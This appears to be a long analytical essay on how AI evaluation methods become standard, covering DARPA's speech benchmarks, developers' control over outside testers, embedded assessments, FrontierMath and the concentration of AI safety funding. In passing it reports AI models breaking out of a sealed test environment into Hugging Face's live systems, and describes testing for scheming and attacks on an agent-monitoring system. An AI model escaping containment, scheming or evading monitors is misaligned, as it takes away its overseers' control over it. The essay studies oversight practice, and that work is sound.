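If someone says "show me flights to Boston" and the machine writes "show me flight to Austin please", it has substituted two words and inserted one, so the error rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The measure is crude because writing "flight" for "flights" counts as much as writing "Austin" for "Boston", which could send the passenger to the wrong city. But anyone with a correct transcript can calculate it for any recording, and two laboratories will get the same answer.

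Wayne's first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model. This statistical method treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, such as parts of sounds, and learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given noise. The statistical system won narrowly, which might have been luck. Five more teams took part the following year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based approach decisively.

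That result counts against the view that a common measure only entrenches the favourites. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, theoretically minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The contest gave supporters of the models a way to prove their case after twenty years out of favour.

Few people liked the method at first. In a slide, Liberman recalls sceptics repeating Pierce's joke that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, and researchers complaining that the method was like being back in first grade. He concludes that it worked despite these objections.

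### Why people who were not paid joined in

Liberman told a 2011 meeting of the AAAS, an American scientific society, that the method started as insurance against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily good way for researchers to communicate. He thought its most important effect may have been to lower barriers to entry, since a newcomer with the training data and scoring software could find out how good an idea was without knowing anyone in the field. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), he adds that common tasks created research communities across organisations and countries, partly through frequent meetings where teams explained what they had done.

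Researchers' behaviour supports this account. Orr and Kang describe how people who had complained about official tests began testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside. This let them keep each small change that lowered the error rate and discard the rest, a practice known as hill climbing. Some laboratories also joined the evaluations without DARPA funding. Their participation is the best evidence in this case that the method was useful, because they had no grant to lose by staying away.

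Joining DARPA's speech recognition evaluation let a laboratory compare its system with everyone else's, so the evaluation became more useful as more laboratories joined. A laboratory without DARPA funding might therefore have joined even if it preferred a different measure. Its participation is not quite evidence that it chose the best available test.

The method's spread to other problems is harder to explain in this way. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started an annual series of workshops on searching text, so that step still involved the original funder. But Liberman, on Language Log, describes the common task method as the standard way to organise research on dozens of problems, including image analysis. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces similar contests into other sciences, including one in protein structure prediction that began in 1994. A biologist gains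 nothing from comparing a protein model with a speech recogniser. Researchers in a distant field might copy a method for its reputation, but would have little reason to keep it for decades if it did not help.

Companies also adopted the approach with their own money. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. The winning team reached the threshold in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the result, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work and the company had meanwhile moved into streaming, where it could observe what people watched instead of asking them to rate it.

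A benchmark can therefore be very useful for organising a competition but a poor guide to what its sponsor needs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, similarly accepts that benchmarks have driven progress but finds the scientific case for them much less clear. Benchmarks can also be useful to developers in ways that have little to do with measurement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that those highlighted at model launches serve largely as marketing.

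### One standard of progress instead of many

Koch and Peterson accept that the common task method worked, but they object to what it displaced. Scientists usually judge a contribution by several standards, such as whether it explains something, how simple it is, and whether it fits established theory. These judgements emerge slowly through peer review and citation. DARPA replaced these standards with one, predictive accuracy, and chose the problems researchers would pursue it on. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are less critical, agree that DARPA had the authority and resources to make this the norm.

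To find out what followed, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including some who had introduced the evaluations at DARPA and NIST. They also searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading AI venues, for keywords associated with five approaches to building AI systems, and estimated how quickly new papers on each approach appeared. From 2013 the rate for deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) rose sharply. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of attention shrank as the field grew quickly.

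They call the outcome a monoculture and think benchmarks helped to produce it. If a paper needs a record score to get published, a researcher's safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. From 2013 that method was usually a neural network. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding more data and computing power was the easiest option because it was sure to bring some improvement, whereas a real intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

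The dates don't fit a simple version of this argument. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and over the next 25 years several families of methods came into fashion under the same emphasis on accuracy, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. The field narrowed only after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. AlexNet closely resembled a design from 1989, but its developers had trained a far larger version on graphics chips, using an unusually large collection of labelled images. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this history and attribute much of the change to hardware, data and the wealth of technology companies. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded deep learning's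 accuracy, while its opacity made it harder to judge research in other ways.

Their numbers also concern ways of building AI, not ways of testing it. A field can use one evaluation method and still explore many kinds of systems, as this one did in the 1990s. The narrowing of approaches is therefore weak evidence that DARPA's money kept better evaluation methods out.

Koch and Peterson offer one example that comes closer. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of how a system's accuracy rises as it sees more training examples. Two systems might both reach 90%, one after 1,000 examples and the other after 100,000. The curve shows that the first needs far less data, a difference that a table of final scores leaves out. Such tables have now largely replaced the curves. Learning curves were well known and took fairly little effort to produce, so they meet part of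 the test for third-degree path dependence. But they mattered less once data became plentiful, and researchers could have published both curves and tables. Nobody has shown that the field lost more by dropping the curves than it saved in effort, which is what it would take to establish an avoidable failure.

### The researchers' own disagreement

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports a second set of interviews, held between November 2022 and May 2023 with 26 researchers who lived through the change in language research. Senior researchers remembered a small community in which everyone knew everyone else and DARPA supplied "patient money", without statements of work or required results. People judged a system by whether it did something no machine had done before.

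One participant credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. By this account, the agency had previously funded wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether researchers had to produce metrics every year to keep their grants. This is one person's memory, and others named Wayne and Sears as key figures. But such a requirement would put much more pressure on researchers than an early gift, because a researcher who needs a grant every year has to accept the funder's measure whether or not it is useful.

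The timing limits how much this pressure can explain. Many interviewees dated the rise of benchmarks in language research to the late 1990s and early 2000s. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, had appeared in 1993, and researchers soon began competing to raise their scores on it. If the interviewees remember correctly, the method was already spreading when Tether arrived, so his rule can't have started the trend, though it may have eliminated the alternatives.

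The participants disagreed sharply about whether the change had helped. Some blamed it for a lack of funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, such as neural networks, which languished until about 2011. The later success of neural networks makes this a serious criticism, but they had also long been slow and difficult to train, and they returned to favour by winning a benchmark contest. Other participants said that common tests had brought people together and helped the field abandon techniques that were elegant but did not work.

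Most of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed now find benchmarks necessary but increasingly insufficient. Gururaja and colleagues also report that better scores are the only results reviewers accept without further justification, and one participant warned that anyone who tries to break with the dominant approach will get bad reviews. Peer review could therefore keep a measure in use after its original funder loses interest. Koch and Peterson quote Kenneth Church, a former head of language research at Baidu, as saying that NIST no longer matters, although the kind of test it ran is everywhere.

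### What the money bought

The effect of DARPA's funding is difficult to separate from the method's merits because DARPA paid for much of what made the method useful, including shared recordings, neutral scoring and regular meetings. These also benefited laboratories that contributed nothing. Even a preview of an article by Liberman and Wayne, from the AI researchers' association AAAI, credits the success to a combination of clear numerical goals, strong funding over many years and the common task method.

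The funding also lasted much longer than an early gift. A chart from ICASSP (2005), a signal-processing conference, tracks word error rates in DARPA's tests from 1988 to 2003. The tests began with people reading aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, then moved on to spoken requests for flights, newspaper text, telephone conversations and news broadcasts. Whenever systems got good at one kind of speech, researchers needed new recordings and transcripts of a harder kind, and an initial grant could not have paid for fifteen years of them. Word error rate remained the measure as the tasks changed, much as AI developers now replace individual benchmarks but still rely on benchmarking.

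The evidence suggests that DARPA's money determined when the method spread through speech research and what it measured, and that the method's usefulness explains why it spread so far beyond the people DARPA paid. The handwriting data of the 1960s show that researchers wanted shared tests before any large funder promoted them. In the 1970s, DARPA spent heavily on a speech programme and set a target for it, but this did not create a standard. Neither case fits the idea that an early funder can establish any method it chooses.

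But the alternative to benchmarks in the 1980s was a programme manager watching for nervous speakers, and almost any objective test would have been better. DARPA did not pay for fifteen years of trials in which, for example, office workers dictated letters with rival systems and researchers measured the time saved. If it had, those trials might have attracted unfunded laboratories too. The case therefore supports the claim that a method has to be useful to last, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the most useful method wins.

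Speech recognition was also unusually easy to test. People agree on what a speaker said, so everyone could see whether a lower error rate meant a better system. A benchmark for dangerous capabilities is meant to predict whether a model would help someone cause serious harm. It has an answer key for its questions, but there is none for checking that prediction. The benchmark's users could go years without learning that it was misleading, and until they did, they would have no reason to switch to a better one.

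## The view that developers and governments set the standard

People who think developers and governments set the standard consider control over access to unreleased models more important than philanthropic money. A foundation can pay for a new way of testing AI models, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model to test, and only a government can require the developer to do so.

### The developer's levers

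Outside evaluators need a developer's invitation to test an unreleased model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the promises that three developers make in their safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind will use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". This wording leaves developers free to pick their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues add that developers negotiate a separate contract for each arrangement and that the public rarely sees the terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies share their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." That gives testers a reason to avoid methods a developer dislikes, though Chan did not name anyone who had done so.

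The developer also decides how much time testers get. In July 2026 some testers complained to Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and soon hit its usage limit. Four days is enough to run an automated benchmark but not an eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, however much money a team has. By limiting time, the developer therefore limits which methods testers can use. Money still limits some tests that would fit the schedule. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

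Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and choose which ones outsiders see. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside tests were often confined to the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo tests models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers. A scheming model could do damage inside the company long before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a sealed-off test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which no test of a finished model could have prevented.

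After testing, a developer can influence what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, mentions no important redactions beyond those it marks in the text. An evaluator cannot know in advance how much a developer will redact.

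Developers also choose which outsiders' findings to report in their system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports them "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant.

Developers most directly influence the choice of method when they decide what to ask an outside assessor to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developers' own account of their practice, describes three roles. An assessor may check or repeat the developer's tests, test the same safety claims with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A developer that only asks assessors to check or repeat its tests keeps its own methods in place. The report also acknowledges that evaluations of dangerous capabilities had no shared technical standards yet, which made results hard to compare.

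### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR and others had argued for some time that testing a model just before release was too late. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

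In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work, and named two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four groups: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

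The terms for METR, Apollo and Transluce differ a good deal. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) sets out METR's terms, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) gives Transluce's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
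|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Redaction | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can remove material in preset categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
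| Other limits on publishing | None reported | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which requests for access the company refused. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the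 groups over time.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there and METR has only Anthropic's permission.

This episode is good evidence for the view that developers set the standard. Evaluators had long wanted deeper access, and they got it within months of two chief executives agreeing to it. Grant funding could not have bought that access. But other events also influenced the executives. They had just had a serious incident, and companies including Anthropic had signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

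The developers also did not dictate the procedure. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement-learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for METR to examine first. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within that run and decides which searches and experiments to carry out.

### When developers and investors pay

Developers can also outspend foundations. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. By comparison, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 in its *Funders*. That money covers all of Epoch AI's work.

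Epoch lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its clients, so several developers have paid the same organisation for evaluations or benchmark work. The best-known result is FrontierMath, whose development OpenAI paid for. It is a set of several hundred original, very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

Epoch presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. It acknowledged the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI's access to the data became widely known only in January 2025, after someone complained on the web forum LessWrong that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the work. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied there that the contract had barred Epoch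 from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. In March 2025 it received $70,000 from Coefficient Giving to improve FrontierMath, and in 2026 it worked with OpenAI on an audit of the data. The case shows that a developer can commission a prominent benchmark and see most of the answers before its rivals do. It is not evidence that OpenAI changed how people test models, because FrontierMath uses a much older format, a set of questions with known answers.

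Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023 as a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers soon began citing the rankings when they launched new models. In 2025 the project became a company, LMArena, which raised $100 million that May in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office.

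The venture money came after the ranking was popular, so it cannot explain why people adopted the ranking. The funding may affect what happens next, because a company with investors needs people to keep using its ranking, while a university project can stop maintaining a ranking once the research is done. The developers in the ranking are also the company's natural customers.

### What the law requires

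Governments could override all of this by naming a method in law. So far they have mostly avoided doing so.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to setting a standard. An appendix quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. But the methods in CSET's summary of the Code are only examples, so developers can choose among them. The Code also requires evaluations to be "state of the art", which means whatever the best evaluators are doing at the time. The Code can therefore turn common practice into a legal expectation, but it doesn't specify what that practice should be.

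Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which applies to large developers of frontier models. Each developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these rules. This makes the audit a compulsory form of evaluation, but the provisions on third parties don't specify any test that anyone must run on a model.

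Public testing institutes choose methods directly, but only for their own work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the US and UK institutes had both tested its o3 model. They took part by agreement, much as METR did, and nobody else had to use their tests. NAAIMES, the international network of such institutes, recommends good practice but cannot enforce it. The UK institute probably has more influence through Inspect, free software that other evaluators use to run their tests.

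The case that governments set the standard is weaker than the case that developers do. Lawmakers have created demand for outside evaluation and, in Illinois, for audits, but they have left the choice of tests to developers and the people developers hire. That could change quickly, since a regulator who rejected a developer's evaluations as inadequate would be setting a standard even if the rules didn't specify one.

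### What evaluators gain from alarming results

Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluators' own incentives also influence which tests get attention. The essay, written after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. Striking new abilities get press coverage, but findings about tendencies are harder to publicize, because a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves 50% of the time, and measuring more carefully adds little.

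Developers, too, have a reason to like alarming results. A test showing that a model can plan a deception or find security holes also shows that the model is capable, which helps a company that wants to look close to building human-level AI. Leicht thinks developers encourage such findings through their decisions about access and what to feature in system cards. Evaluators and developers can therefore favour the same kind of test without agreeing to do so.

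Leicht also worries about who funds evaluators. Many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that want laws to require evaluations, so the policy groups are in effect lobbying for work that would go to their sister organisations. Leicht proposes separating the two by making evaluators ordinary, less mission-driven companies, which government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire. Leicht concedes that the transition is risky. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft a California AI safety bill while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company, and Leicht thinks this overlap reduced political support for the bill, even though the overlap was eventually resolved.

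Leicht's argument about incentives is plausible, but it relies on examples rather than counts of the tests of each kind that evaluators ran or developers published. Events since then partly contradict it. OpenAI's embedded assessments concentrate on tendencies, such as whether its models try to subvert their safeguards, and Transluce will review how well the company's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Leicht feared that these less glamorous measurements would lose out. But it took an actual break-in to make them a priority, which suggests that the incentives Leicht describes were real.

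### Who wrote the menu

Supporters of the lock-in view can accept nearly all of this and still argue that developers and lawmakers choose only among methods that early funders paid others to develop.

There is decent evidence for this. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside work as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these included the time horizon developed by METR, which relies on donations. The time horizon measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Apollo Research published an evaluation of scheming in six leading models in December 2024, and its *Scheming research* lists its tests for scheming and sabotage as appearing in OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. In both cases, OpenAI adopted a test that an outside organisation had designed.

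Embedded assessments followed the same pattern. Apollo Research had already proposed how to conduct them when OpenAI gave it access. On September 30, 2026, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims, and said Apollo hoped developers would adopt this design. Less than seven weeks later, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced an assessment at OpenAI in four areas, each corresponding to a claim such as "training did not incentivize subversion".

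Even FrontierMath depended on earlier philanthropy. Epoch had received about $13 million from Coefficient Giving by the time it presented the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's list. OpenAI paid for the problems, but the organisation it hired had already had foundation support for more than two years. Leicht argues more generally that safety-minded funders ensured that evaluation organisations survived early on, when the commercial market would not have paid for tests of more distant risks.

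Some of the available methods came from other industries, though. Inspectors have long worked on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and companies already have their accounts audited every year. Anthropic's money may add new methods. The work planned with Accenture consists of existing ones, namely red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, but $2 billion could pay for developing many others if the companies wanted them.

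For the lock-in view to hold, the reply must also show that different early funders would have led to a different set of tests, and that developers would have chosen from that set instead. Showing that funded organisations designed the tests is not enough, because any test designer needs funding. If METR's staff would have measured time horizons whoever funded them, their donors made the work possible but did not determine its content. The lock-in view is more plausible if there were only a few early funders.

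## How concentrated the funding is

A small set of funders pays for much of the outside evaluation that developers cite, but developers run most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, matched each evaluation in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate.

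Philanthropists therefore paid to run at most a third of these evaluations, and probably fewer, since companies and governments also fund outside work. But a developer that runs a test in-house may have taken the method from an outside group, so whoever paid to run a test may not have paid to invent it.

The group of outside evaluators is small. Brundage and colleagues name four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and the US and UK government institutes as examples. If METR tests models for several developers, the funding result links every METR donor to each of those tests, so a single grant can look like repeated support.

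### More concentrated than chance

The usual measure of concentration is an index that squares each funder's percentage share and adds the results. It is close to 0 when there are many small funders and reaches 10,000 when there is only one.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found funding significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The comparison is needed because even random funding would be somewhat concentrated. Suppose a lottery assigns each of 20 evaluations to one of ten funders. An even split would give every funder 10% and an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. But in most lotteries some funders draw four or five evaluations and others draw none, and the index averages 1,450. Only an index well above 1,450 would suggest a cause other than luck.

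Whether funding is more concentrated than chance would produce is still a fairly weak test. Funders differ in wealth and in what they care about, so almost any field with one rich foundation would pass.

The study was also limited to what evaluators and funders disclose, and system cards cover only what developers decide to cite. Another ICML paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. A count based on system cards misses any of that outside work the developers left out, and its funders.

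### How much comes from one funder

The best public figures on funder size cover AI safety philanthropy as a whole. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. (Manifund is itself a small funder that runs a public grants platform.) The table below shows the index for both years.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Share squared | 2026 forecast, $ million | Share | Share squared |
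|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 5,218 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 112 | 200 | 10.8% | 117 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 38 | 64 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 28 | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 7 | 40 | 2.2% | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 3 | 20 | 1.1% | 1 |
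| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 182 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | – | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | 6 |
| Smaller funders (two in 2025, four in 2026) | 7 | 1.3% | 1 | 33 | 1.8% | 1 |
| Total | 566 | 100% | About 5,400 | 1,852 | 100% | About 3,300 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for all but about 190 points of the 2025 index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for the 2026 forecasts. Coefficient Giving expects to more than double its giving in 2026, but the index falls because the other funders expect theirs to grow even faster.

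Several of these figures are approximate. Manifund got $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would lower the index to about 5,000. Some money is also counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which now makes grants of its own. Manifund does not think such overlaps change the overall picture, and they are very unlikely to because one funder is so far ahead.

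The 2026 column is less reliable because it consists largely of expected funding. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and Macroscopic promised "up to" $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. If none of the foundation's money arrived in 2026, the index would be about 4,200 instead of 3,300.

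### Counting decisions instead of funds

A list of funds can also overstate the number of independent donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2026 Moskovitz provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, nearly as much as Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor. That year he also pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting those sums as Coefficient Giving's raises the 2026 index to about 3,500.

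Funds share advisers as well as donors. The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme includes JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient Giving until 2025. Michael Belinsky led the programme until July 2026, when he moved to the OpenAI Foundation. These links could make funders' choices less independent than they appear in the table, though they don't show that these people agree about how to evaluate models.

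Other arrangements spread decisions across more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators, whose views on AI vary a good deal. Several people can help decide where one donor's money goes, so the index, which measures funding by source, is only a rough guide to how many people make the decisions.

### The early years

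The period that matters most for lock-in is 2022 to 2024, but Manifund's table starts in 2025. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, posted on LessWrong in mid-2026, noted that the big funders, except the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Funding was therefore probably already concentrated in the earlier period, although each funder's share may have been different.

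In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million. Longview gave at most about $30 million, since its 2025 total was more than double its 2024 total, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million. For these four funders, the index is roughly 5,200. Including funders without a published 2024 figure would lower it, perhaps by a thousand points, but Coefficient Giving would still account for well over half the money.

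All these sums cover AI safety in general, from training courses to research on how models work internally. The most useful evidence on evaluation specifically is *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, one analyst's review of Open Philanthropy's public grants database. By October 2024, the database listed $28 million in technical safety grants for that year, of which 68% (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarking. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks.

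Evaluation's 68% share of technical grants is in large part the result of a fall in other grants. Open Philanthropy's technical grants for work other than evaluation fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and the analyst projected only $11 million for 2024. The analyst classified most grants by their names alone and expected some errors.

The database was also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in technical AI safety grants for all of 2024. If the two totals cover the same kind of grant, the database is missing $18 million. Evaluation then received about 41% of the year's funding if none of the missing money went to it, and about 80% if all of it did. Even the lower figure makes evaluation a leading priority of the largest funder while the field was young.

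This is a different kind of concentration from the one the index measures. One funder put much of its technical budget into one activity, but that does not establish what share of all evaluation money it supplied. The $19 million was about a ninth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed across its wider AI safety work in 2024, so a funder's share of AI safety money could be very different from its share of evaluation money.

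The 2024 pattern may not hold in later years either. In 2025 the funder's technical giving more than tripled to $157 million, after a call for proposals covering several research directions. The funder has continued to support evaluation, and in 2026 it announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI that includes money to expand Epoch's benchmarking.

### Governments and developers

Manifund's table leaves out public budgets, including a large one for the UK's AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

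Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the extra money at $161 million. At the same exchange rate, the institute's 2025/26 budget is about $89 million, more than any philanthropic funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress set aside $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, NIST, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists the centre's budget as $11 million, with a planned increase to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Until then, Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI, at roughly $23 million a year, is about twice the centre's budget.

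Adding the British and American institutes to the 2025 table cuts the index from 5,400 to about 4,100. They would probably make a bigger difference in a table of evaluation funding alone, because testing models is central to the British institute's work, whereas most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money goes elsewhere. The British government may well have spent more on evaluating frontier models than any foundation did, though nobody has published a breakdown to confirm this. The institute also funds other research, including through a pooled fund for alignment work.

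Public money also works differently from grants. The institute runs tests itself, while a foundation's grants can establish an outside organisation that offers its methods to every developer. A dollar of each may therefore affect which methods become standard differently, and a single index that combines them doesn't show that difference.

Some developer money reaches outside researchers through intermediaries. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients. One of them, Apollo Research, was funded to work on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Apollo has also received money from the foundation of the German investor Jan Beckers, so it does not depend on one source. These sums exclude developers' own testing, which produces most of the evaluations in system cards and presumably costs much more.

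### Who has influence over benchmarks

A funder can dominate a field financially while other organisations produce the tests people use. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, measured this second kind of concentration. They took 134 benchmarks from a public registry, keeping those whose paper, code and data were all openly available, and gave each one a score:

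Influence = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

GitHub is a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. Cebrian and colleagues divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions, then added up each institution's shares.

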